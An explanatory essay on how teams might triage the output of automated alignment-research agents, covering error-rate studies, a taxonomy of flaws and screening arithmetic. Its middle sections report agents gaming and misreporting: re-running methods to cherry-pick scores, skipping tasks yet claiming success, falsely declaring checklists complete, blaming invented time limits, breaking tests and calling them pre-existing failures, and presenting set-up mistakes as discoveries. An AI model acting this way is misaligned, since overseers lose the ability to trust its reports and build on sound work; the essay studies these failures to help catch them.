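# Sorting automated alignment research when about half of it is wrong

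## What automated alignment research produces

Alignment research is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems follow human intent and human values. Much of it consists of experiments. For example, a researcher may measure how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees (called sycophancy), then train the model to keep its answer and check for side effects. Some of the work is mathematics, and some is closer to philosophy, such as the question of what would count as evidence that a system more capable than its makers is safe. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the long-term problem as how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent, but offers no solution. The usual training methods rely on people to judge what a model does, and people will not reliably judge systems much smarter than they are.

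An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Given a goal, it takes an action such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result, and repeats until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that does alignment research, from the idea to the write-up, with little human help.

### Where the plan came from

The plan to automate alignment research predates the agents that now do it. In 2022 Jan Leike, who ran alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that researchers could build a more modest system and use it to find better alignment techniques, rather than solve the alignment problem once and for all. That August OpenAI made the idea company policy in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu based the policy on their belief that evaluating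 alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance, so they expected human researchers to spend more and more of their effort reviewing AI systems' work. Most of the later disagreement about automated alignment research is about whether that belief is correct. The three also warned that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run many copies of it. The company gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike said the aim was to hand over as many alignment tasks as possible. The team never received the promised computing power, according to half a dozen sources who spoke to Fortune (2024).

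Laboratories now do some of what the plan described. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Across OpenAI's research, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, though people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Anthropic had its Claude agents devise training methods to counter ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy.

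### One cycle of research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the full account of that Anthropic project, describes most clearly how an automated alignment researcher spends its time. Five agents work in parallel on one failure of one small model, and each repeats the same cycle.

1. Reading. Before the five start, four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey, with a short recipe for each known method. At the start of every cycle an agent reads this survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web again and ranks a few candidate methods.
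2. Proposing. The agent writes up its first choice as a short paper without results: the motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system freezes this text before any result exists, so that the agent cannot fit the story to the numbers afterwards.
3. Coding. The agent writes the training program. A monitor, itself an AI model, reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects any material mismatch.
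4. Running. The program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Analysing. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and checks whether it has lost general ability. The agent receives the scores but never the test questions.
6. Writing. The result goes to a shared forum together with the code, and the other agents can build on it.

The next cycle begins in a fresh session, where the agent's only memory of earlier attempts is a file of notes. The cycles continue for up to 48 hours. Other teams let the agents decide the order of work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project from earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that a fixed workflow made their agents perform worse because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tried a small test of the premise.

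Automated alignment research soon produces more than people can read carefully. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods at about $4 per agent-hour, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid human researchers.

### Six kinds of finding

From here on, a finding is one piece of research output that a team must accept, check further or discard. A finding is flawed if its main claim does not hold, even if it looks sound. Findings come in six kinds.

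- A training method with a score is a recipe for changing a model, plus a number for how well the recipe worked. One of the Claude agents' recipes closed 82% of the gap between a small model's score on deception tests and a perfect score.
- An experimental claim about model behaviour states what a model does under given conditions. An example from human researchers at Anthropic is that Claude Opus 4.7, when it faces an impossible coding task, tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time.
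- An evaluation or audit is a test of a model, or the verdict that the test returns. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, one model invents conversations meant to draw out bad behaviour and a judge model grades the worst moment, in Chen and colleagues' version from 1 to 10.
- A proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions by logical steps. It might show that, if a judge makes only errors of a certain type, a given training rule never rewards a false answer.
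- A research proposal is a plan for work that nobody has done yet, with an argument that it is worth doing. The short papers in the cycle above begin life as proposals, for instance to train a model on its own non-sycophantic answers so that it stops giving in to users.
- A synthesis of evidence draws one conclusion from several results. Partway through the sycophancy run, an agent concluded from two recent papers that a model forgets less of its general ability if it learns from its own outputs with its original version as the teacher.

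The most ambitious synthesis is the overall safety assessment, which combines many findings into a judgement of how likely a model is to be safe. The term comes from Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They treat the assessment as the final product of automated alignment research because developers use it to decide whether to deploy the next model.

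One cycle can produce several kinds of output. The frozen paper is a proposal. After training, it becomes a method with a score. If the agent adds a note on why the method worked, that note is an experimental claim. The score can be right even if the explanation is wrong, so a team has to judge them separately.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some of these kinds are much easier to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from Leike. Crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment or proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do over what a paper's results imply.

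A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the rule for deciding is hard to write down. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when they are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. People then approve wrong answers in a consistent pattern, so asking more people does not help.

Such tasks are especially common in alignment research. A researcher who wants a more capable model can train it, test it and see whether the score rose. But nobody can safely test whether a powerful system is aligned by releasing it where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. That judgement is fuzzy even when the experiments give clear results.

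In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the field slightly differently, according to how people check the work. Some work is judged by whether a number went up. Normal science is judged by whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is correct. Conceptual research can be checked only by thinking about it. Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that experiments or formal methods can check, and he would use large amounts of it to make conceptual research safer to automate.

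Scored methods and proofs lie near the crisp end of this line, proposals and syntheses near the fuzzy end, and behavioural claims and audits somewhere between. This placement is rough because crisp work involves many small fuzzy decisions. An agent that builds an audit must choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript, and these choices affect the verdict.

The distinction may also explain why two results seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that starting their agents from an experienced researcher's idea brought no improvement. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal part in research by agents, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen's agents were raising scores on tests that people had already chosen, whereas the task in *Aligning Autoresearch* was to create a new benchmark, which is much less clearly defined.

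### Three questions for a checker

Whatever the kind, a person or program that checks a finding can ask three things about it.

Reproducing a result means re-running the same code on the same data and comparing the outcome with the reported one. This exposes invented numbers, missing steps and code that does not do what the write-up describes. It does not expose luck, because a lucky run will usually get a similarly high score if the checker repeats it with the same random settings. Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught relied on luck, since it consisted of running an unchanged method again in the hope of a higher score.

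Replication tests a claim again with new runs, new data or another model. Wen and colleagues took two methods that their agents had found using chat preference data and tested them on mathematics and programming. One worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the larger model's untrained abilities, which were weaker in programming. They also tried one of their best methods in Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The original scores could reproduce perfectly and still apply to fewer settings than a reader would assume.

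A result is valid if it means what the write-up says it means, and re-running the experiment can't establish that. Chen and colleagues write in their main text that the best methods preserve general capability. In the appendix, they report that scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods passed because the test set was small and the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The check "rules out a collapse", as the appendix puts it, but doesn't show that nothing changed. Someone who read only the summary could therefore come away with a false belief, even if repeating every run gave the same numbers.

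How much the first two questions can settle depends on the kind of finding.

| Kind of finding | What a re-run or mechanical check can settle | What remains for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training method with a score | Whether the score comes back, and whether it holds on other models | Whether the score tracks the behaviour that matters |
| Experimental claim | Whether the effect appears again | Whether the explanation is right and the conditions resemble real use |
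| Evaluation or audit | Whether the same model gets the same verdict | Whether the test measures what its name promises |
| Proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the assumptions fit real systems |
| Research proposal | Nothing until someone does the work | Whether the work is worth doing |
| Synthesis of evidence | Whether each cited result stands | How much the results weigh together |

The last row is easy to misjudge because several results can share the same error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a model is safe. If all ten share one mistaken assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, even though a checker who read them one at a time might find no fault in any.

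### A stream that is half wrong

When about half of the findings are wrong and a team cannot tell which half by looking, a team that accepts everything will build on errors. A team that checks everything closely will use up most of the time the agents saved. The team therefore has to triage, deciding which findings get its limited checking time, in what order and how deeply.

"Half" is a convenient approximation. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. An unfinished task differs from a flawed finding, since many failures are obvious, and error rates vary widely by task. Whether errors can be spotted by looking matters as much as how many there are. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and play down its problems,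 mostly on harder tasks, so a confident write-up is poor evidence of a sound result. The errors considered here are honest mistakes and shortcuts. Deliberate sabotage by an agent is a separate problem, which Bowkis and colleagues also set aside.

There are four main views on how to sort such a stream.

1. Give agents only work that a measurement can grade, and grade it on a held-out test, one that the agent never sees and cannot optimise against.
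2. Rely on proofs written in a formal language, which a proof checker (a program such as Lean) verifies step by step, so that it no longer matters who or what wrote them.
3. Let AI reviewers and replicators go through everything first, and keep human time for the findings that they pass or cannot agree on.
4. Treat the errors that get through all of this as the main danger, because review removes the mistakes that people can spot and leaves the ones they cannot.

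## How often the outputs are wrong, and how

The premise that about half of the output is wrong is based on measurements of related kinds of work. OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish its researchers' tasks, the research group Epoch AI has graded models on its own staff's work, and outside scientists have checked reports by Kosmos, a system for scientific discovery. The success rates range from zero to more than 80%, and much of the variation comes from differences in what each team counted.

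### Research tasks at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The type of work made a bigger difference than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25% when they wrote the code that serves models to users.

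The other 54% is not an error rate, because it includes obvious failures as well as tasks that the agent finished correctly after a researcher stepped in once. The results of those assisted tasks may be sound. OpenAI noted in its September report that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

The 46% counted as successes may not all be right either. An AI classifier judged whether each task in the September figures had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded the cases where the outcome was uncertain. For example, if 30 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and the classifier counted 32 successes among the other 70, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. A team sorting findings would most want to know about the uncertain cases, because they include the work whose flaws are hardest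 to see.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better delegation could account for part of the doubling since March. The figures are also limited evidence about alignment research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote between January and August, so the success rates mostly measure work nearer the crisp end of the spectrum.

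### Epoch AI's own work

In an early trial, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get the best available agents to do his job, and they failed every task. Epoch AI studies the progress of AI, and its staff read papers, analyse data, plan experiments and make charts. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho argued that people should regularly repeat such tests on tasks from their own work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a larger version of the test that October. Graders compare each output with a rubric, a list of what they would look for in an employee's work. The score is the share of rubric items that the output meets, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

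Newer models score higher on average, but all six that Hong (2026) tested in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* still fell short of the employee standard on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

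A model can score 82% without completing any task acceptably, because the rubric gives credit for each part separately. A research plan can state a good question and cite the right literature, yet contain no experiment that anyone could run. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in October, when models produced promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. The average score may also understate progress, because removing solved tasks lowers it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

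### Kosmos and its outside audit

An earlier evaluation checked individual statements in reports written by Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing data and searching the literature. It then writes a report that cites code or a published paper for each statement. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had independent scientists check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate, but the rate depended on the kind of statement.

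| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The last figure is imprecise because it is based on only 19 statements, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 77%. Three reports are also too few to show much about how quality varies between reports. Still, Kosmos was least accurate when interpreting its results, and the main claim of a research paper is usually an interpretation.

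A system whose individual statements are mostly right can still produce findings that are wrong about half the time, because a finding can rest on several statements. If a finding rests on three statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, all three are right about half the time (0.794³ ≈ 0.50). With ten statements, the chance drops to about 10%. Errors in real reports probably cluster, which would leave more reports entirely correct than this calculation suggests.

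In *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside audit of Kosmos, Humza Nusrat and Omar Nusrat compared three of its hypotheses in radiation biology with predictions from randomly chosen genes. One, that the activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation, held up well. Another, that a set of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment, was plausible but uncertain. The third was false. Kosmos proposed that a cell's capacity to respond to DNA damage predicts the later response of p53, a gene that helps control damaged cells, but its score did no better than random sets of five genes. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but the audit shows that a hypothesis can come with a detailed analysis and still fail a simple comparison that its author never made.

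### What an error rate depends on

The error rate depends first on the task. Suppose that a team's agents split their attempts evenly between monitoring training runs and writing code to serve models. At OpenAI's rates, one kind of work would fail about one time in five and the other three times in four, for an overall success rate of 52%. The team would do better to check the two at different depths than to assume that every output has an even chance of being wrong.

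The standard used to judge outputs can change the error rate just as much. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as the professional a client had paid to do them. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the test first appeared. Human evaluators compared each result with the professional's, so useful but weaker work counted as a failure. The projects include architecture, animation and audio, which have little to do with alignment research, but the choice of standard matters in alignment research too. "The code ran" is easier to meet than "the claim is true", which is easier to meet than "the claim is safe to rely on when deploying a model".

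The grader may also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. If every broken task rejected correct answers, a perfect programmer would score only about 70%. Lenient graders make the opposite error and accept flawed work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) evaluates papers written by agents using both an automatic reviewer and a peer review that also considers the underlying research files. It concludes that nobody should trust the automatic reviewer on its own.

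For these reasons, "about half" is a useful planning assumption for research tasks of a few hours, but the error rate varies with the type of work. The assumption is too pessimistic for routine monitoring and, as Epoch's results suggest, may be too optimistic for work that depends on judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set agents a harder goal: to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The human paper's technique trains a model on lessons from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

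### Work that looks finished

Error rates would matter less if agents reliably reported their own failures. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, described in detail how they often fail to do so. His account draws mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which he ran for long periods on large, hard-to-check tasks.

The agents tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially when it was hard to tell whether those parts were done, and then report success. In one small project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse (a language model's tendency to learn "A is B" but miss that "B is A") and test some further ideas. The agent often left out substantial parts without saying so. Opus 4.6 did better but also tended to stop early. Its working memory holds a million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or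 part of one), and it would stop at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000.

Instructions to be thorough helped only partly. Greenblatt wrote an exit checklist and blocked the agent from stopping until it declared that it had completed every item. Sometimes it declared this when it had not. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, the first agent cited time constraints that did not exist. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on certain sets of very hard tasks that lacked clean automatic grading and had an obvious shortcut close to the intended method. AI reviewers caught many of the problems, but persuasive write-ups sometimes misled them too.

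Greenblatt's best guess at the cause is that training rewarded agents for appearing to succeed on tasks where the grader could not tell apparent success from real success. He does not think the agents were intentionally sabotaging the work. When he asked an agent directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Asking is an easy check, but it can uncover only the flaws that the agent is able to recognise.

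Greenblatt's account is limited evidence. It contains few counts, and he says that his way of using the models makes these problems more common and more visible than in ordinary, closely supervised programming. But automated alignment research, like his work, involves long runs, little supervision and results that are hard to grade.

Staff at AI companies disputed the post's emphasis more than its observations. One employee, who had at times described current models as pretty aligned, replied that the post left out the good news. This employee thought the models do not scheme against their overseers or pursue harmful goals across many settings, and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less certain that they never act strategically to cover up an error. Some readers thought many of the failures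 reflected limited ability rather than poor alignment. Others had seen the same behaviour. One programmer wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed it had already been failing, almost never checking whether it had.

The dispute over whether agents lack the skill or the inclination to finish experiments matters a lot for predicting what more powerful systems will do, but less for triage, because a team has to find the missing half of an experiment either way.

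Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

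The year runs until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic said that its next model, Opus 4.7, had improved on many of these behaviours, but later tests still found overstatement. Owen and Bye subtitled their October article "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", and that month Hong and colleagues described GPT-6 Astra presenting a mistake in its own set-up as a discovery. Newer models therefore still have the problem, but these tests can't establish whether it has become rarer, because neither repeated Greenblatt's tasks.

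### Seven kinds of flaw

The list below orders the flaws in these accounts roughly by how much a checker has to look at before noticing them, starting with the easiest to see.

1. Broken code. The program fails, or does something other than what the write-up describes. One of Greenblatt's agents ran a script to set up new development machines, received error messages and reported that the task was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. Running the code again usually exposes such a flaw.

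2. Invented sources. A language model can cite a paper that does not exist. OpenAI warned of this when it presented GPT-5's contributions to science: the model sometimes made up citations, mechanisms or proofs that appeared plausible. A search quickly exposes an invented title. It takes longer to find that a real paper does not support the sentence that cites it, because somebody has to read the paper.

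3. Skipped steps. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets one job wait while another runs. The agent added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed, because they exercised code that had not changed. The agent's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. To see the flaw, a checker must compare the result with the original instructions and look for what is absent.

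4. Selection among noisy results. An agent makes several attempts and reports the one that looks best, as Chen and colleagues' agents did when they re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. Selection can also affect the error bars. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, asked Claude for a plot with a standard uncertainty band that combined three sources of variation. Claude decided that one source was too large and dropped it, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The finished plot looked great, and only the record of how Claude had made it revealed the problem.

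5. A missing control. A control is a comparison that shows what would happen without the supposed cause. The 12 genes that Kosmos proposed for prostate cancer reached a concordance index of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by outcome. That sounds like a modest success. The outside audit found, however, that an effect of this size was not unique to those genes. The score alone would not have told a reader this, and a re-run would have returned the same 0.61.

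6. A measure that does not capture the concept. Greenblatt had agents build a set of multi-hop questions, which test whether a model can combine facts. To name the country where a book's author was born, for instance, a model must first work out who the author is. The first version of the dataset gave away the intermediate answer in the question, so a high score would have shown only that a model could take the remaining step. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent displayed a neat sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it noticed the flaw immediately. Reading one question is enough to catch a leak like this. A test of honesty or sycophancy can miss its target in subtler ways that no single question reveals.

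7. A conclusion stronger than the data. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. The code worked and the percentage was correct. A second run with the same settings would presumably have confirmed it, because the mistake lay in the step from the number to its meaning.

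The order depends on what the checker has access to. With only GPT-6 Astra's summary, a checker would have to guess that the token limit was too low, but the logs would show that more than a fifth of the runs ended without an answer. Skipped steps are similar. Greenblatt's converted program looked complete in the agent's description, but a quick trial showed that it did not work.

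## The arithmetic of screening and checking

Suppose a team's agents produce 200 findings a month, of which 100 are sound. The team starts with a screen, a quick check applied to every finding, such as an AI reviewer with a list of common errors. The screen's catch rate is the share of flawed findings it rejects, and its pass rate is the share of sound findings it accepts. With a catch rate of 80% and a pass rate of 90%, the screen accepts 90 sound findings and 20 flawed ones. The precision, the share of accepted findings that are sound, is then 90 out of 110, or 82%.

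### The precision formula

Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of findings that are sound before any check. Let p be the pass rate and c the catch rate. Sound findings that the screen accepts make up b × p of the month's output, and flawed findings that it accepts make up (1 − b) × (1 − c). Precision is the sound part of everything accepted:

precision = b × p / [b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − c)]

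In the example this is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%.

A screen's effect is easier to see in odds. Before the screen, there is one sound finding for every flawed one. The screen multiplies those odds by p / (1 − c), here 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so it accepts 4.5 sound findings for every flawed one. If the flaws are subtle and the catch rate falls to 40%, the multiplier is only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The screen then accepts 90 sound findings and 60 flawed ones, and precision drops to 60%. Raising the catch rate improves precision much more than raising the pass rate does. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would double the multiplier to 9, whereas a perfect pass rate would raise it only to 5.

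The formula has a well-known relative in medicine. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, asked what share of published positive findings are true. In his model the check is a statistical test of a hypothesis. R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, α is the chance that a test supports a false hypothesis, and β is the chance that it misses a true one. The share of positive findings that are true is then

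(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

This is the precision formula with different symbols, where R is b / (1 − b), 1 − β is the pass rate, and α is 1 minus the catch rate. Setting R = 1, β = 0.1 and α = 0.2 gives 82% again.

Ioannidis also added a term for bias, u, which is the share of would-be negative results that researchers nevertheless report as positive. For a screen, u can stand for the share of would-be rejections that a persuasive write-up turns into acceptances. If u is 10%, the screen in the example accepts 91 sound findings and 28 flawed ones, and precision falls from 82% to 76%. In a reply to critics, Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that bias keeps precision from exceeding 1 − u / (R + u), even if the test makes no other errors. With R = 1 and u = 10%, that limit is 91%.

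The critics were Goodman and Greenland (2007), whose comment is also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that the model gives even good studies too little weight as evidence, which makes its gloomy conclusion partly circular. Ioannidis answered that the findings in his examples had between a 0.1% and an 85% chance of being true, depending on the type of study. Both sides used practically the same mathematics but disagreed about the inputs. A team that uses the formula for triage also has to estimate its inputs, b, p and c, before it can trust the result.

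### What the inputs might be

The base rate depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code. If these were base rates for findings, the same screen would have a precision of 94% for the first and 60% for the second. A good screen on work that is usually wrong therefore does no better than a poor screen on work that is right half the time. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (Ulrich and Miller, 2020) similarly concludes that the base rate of true effects is the main factor in how often results replicate in human science.

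Catch rates have been measured, at least in mathematics. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested AI checkers on written proofs and allowed them to reject at most 10% of the valid ones. A single model that judged each research-level proof as a whole caught 43% of the invalid proofs. In their own method, a model searches the proof piece by piece for possible errors, then a validator decides whether each alleged error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. With the same underlying model, this method caught 61% of invalid research-level proofs and 78% of invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The 40% and 80% in the example are therefore realistic, though Nie and colleagues deliberately used weaker models to imitate problems too hard for the checker. They also chose the cut-off for rejection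 on the same problems that they scored, so results on new work will probably be somewhat worse.

The choice of cut-off affects both how many sound findings are rejected and how many flawed ones are kept. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections, their method's average catch rate on research-level proofs fell from 61% to 50%. At that setting, a screen of the 200 findings would keep all 100 sound ones and 50 flawed ones. The setting that allows some false rejections would keep 90 sound and 39 flawed. Precision hardly differs (67% and 70%). A team looking for rare good ideas would prefer the first setting because it keeps ten more sound findings, while a team about to build on whatever it accepts would prefer the second because it removes eleven more flawed ones.

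Producing more findings does not improve precision. If the agents' output doubles to 400, the screen accepts 180 sound findings and 40 flawed ones, so 82% of the accepted findings are still sound. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the same point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about programs that a model rewrites until one passes a set of tests. If the tests sometimes pass wrong programs, further attempts cannot make a passing program more likely to be correct, so accuracy has a ceiling at any compute budget.

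Testing the same idea many times can even lower precision if the agent reports only a success. Suppose that half of all ideas work, and that an experiment detects a working idea 80% of the time and gives a false alarm for a useless one 5% of the time. After one experiment, a positive result is right 94% of the time. After ten experiments, a useless idea has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and an agent that reports any success is right only 71% of the time.

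The remedy is to count how many of the experiments succeeded. If the team in the last example accepts an idea only when at least three of the ten experiments succeed, precision rises to 99%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to cases where several independent studies agree. In a harder case, with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, they calculated a precision of 90% under the same requirement, or 74% if each study had only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. Their calculation leaves out bias. McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, warn that whatever makes the original findings unreliable also makes the replications unreliable.

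A second screen works the same way as a second study. If it is as good as the first and independent of it, it multiplies the odds that a finding is sound by 4.5 again. Of the 90 sound and 20 flawed findings that passed the first screen, it accepts 81 sound and 4 flawed, a precision of 95%. If it tends to miss the same flaws as the first, it removes fewer of the 20, and in the worst case none.

### Adding reviewer time

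Screens take little time, but a full check, such as an independent re-run or a close reading by an expert, takes much more. Suppose a full check takes 10 hours and always gives the right answer, and the team has 400 reviewer hours a month. It can then fully check 40 findings a month. If it picks them at random from the original 200, it will confirm about 20 sound ones, compared with about 33 if it picks them from the 110 that passed the screen.

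| What the team does | Sound findings in use | Flawed findings in use |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 100 |
| One screen | 90 | 20 |
| Two independent screens | 81 | 4 |
| 40 full checks at random, use only confirmed findings | 20 | 0 |
| One screen and 40 full checks, use only confirmed findings | 33 | 0 |
| One screen and 40 full checks, use everything not rejected | 90 | 13 |

Every option either loses sound findings or keeps flawed ones. The first screen discards 10 sound findings, and a second would discard 9 more. After one screen and 40 full checks, 70 accepted findings remain that nobody has fully checked, about 57 of them sound and 13 flawed. The team can use them and build on 13 errors, or set them aside and leave more than half of the month's sound work unused. The 400 hours of full checks removed only 7 of the 20 flawed findings, while a second independent screen would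 have removed 16 and taken almost no human time.

Recovering the sound findings that the screen rejected also takes a lot of time. The rejected pile holds 10 sound findings and 80 flawed ones, so a reviewer would spend 90 hours on average to recover each sound one.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) measures the shortage as "verification pressure", which is the number of claims times the effort needed to check one, divided by the capacity for checking. For the 200 findings it is 200 × 10 / 400 = 5, so the team can check one in five. Screening cuts the findings to 110 and the pressure to 2.75, so the team can check 36% of them. If the agents then double their output, that share halves.

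A screen saves the most time when sound findings are rare. Nie and colleagues count the human reviews needed for each valid result, which is 1 divided by the precision. If only 5% of findings were sound, a reviewer who picked at random would read 20 to find a sound one. With the screen that catches 80% of flaws, the reviewer would read about 5, and with the one that catches 40%, about 14.

If the screen returns only pass or fail, producing more findings doesn't help. About 33 of the 40 fully checked findings will be sound whether the accepted pile holds 110 or 1,100. A screen that returns a score lets the team check the top 40 first. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) calculates how much this can help. If the scores follow a bell curve, a pool with 1,000 findings per full check gives less than twice the advantage of a pool with 10. A much larger pool helps substantially more only if the screen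 occasionally, and correctly, scores a finding far above the rest. According to *NOVA* (2026), an analysis of the limits of discovery by AI, no general rule can divide a budget between producing findings and verifying them, because the best split depends on how quickly the chance of being valid falls as you go down the ranking.

More output may also weaken the screen. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models a journal whose editor cannot see how good researchers are and judges them partly by the ambition of their projects. This works while ambitious projects are hard for weak researchers to imitate. As AI makes research easier to produce, ambition becomes a weaker signal of quality. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink, even if the editor allocates reviews as well as possible. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production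 would do no harm and might increase verified knowledge. Reviewers in the model also spend less time on reviews that establish less, but this may not apply to a laboratory, which can assign staff to review. The weaker signal does affect laboratories, because a long report with many extra experiments used to be some evidence of careful work, and an agent can now produce one for a few dollars.

### When a conclusion needs several findings

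Errors compound across findings as they do across the statements within one finding. If a conclusion needs five independent findings and each is 82% likely to be sound, the chance that all five are sound is only 37% (0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37). That chance is 8% if the findings passed the weak screen, which has a precision of 60%, and nearly 80% if they passed two good independent screens. For a 90% chance that all five are sound, each would have to be about 98% likely to be sound.

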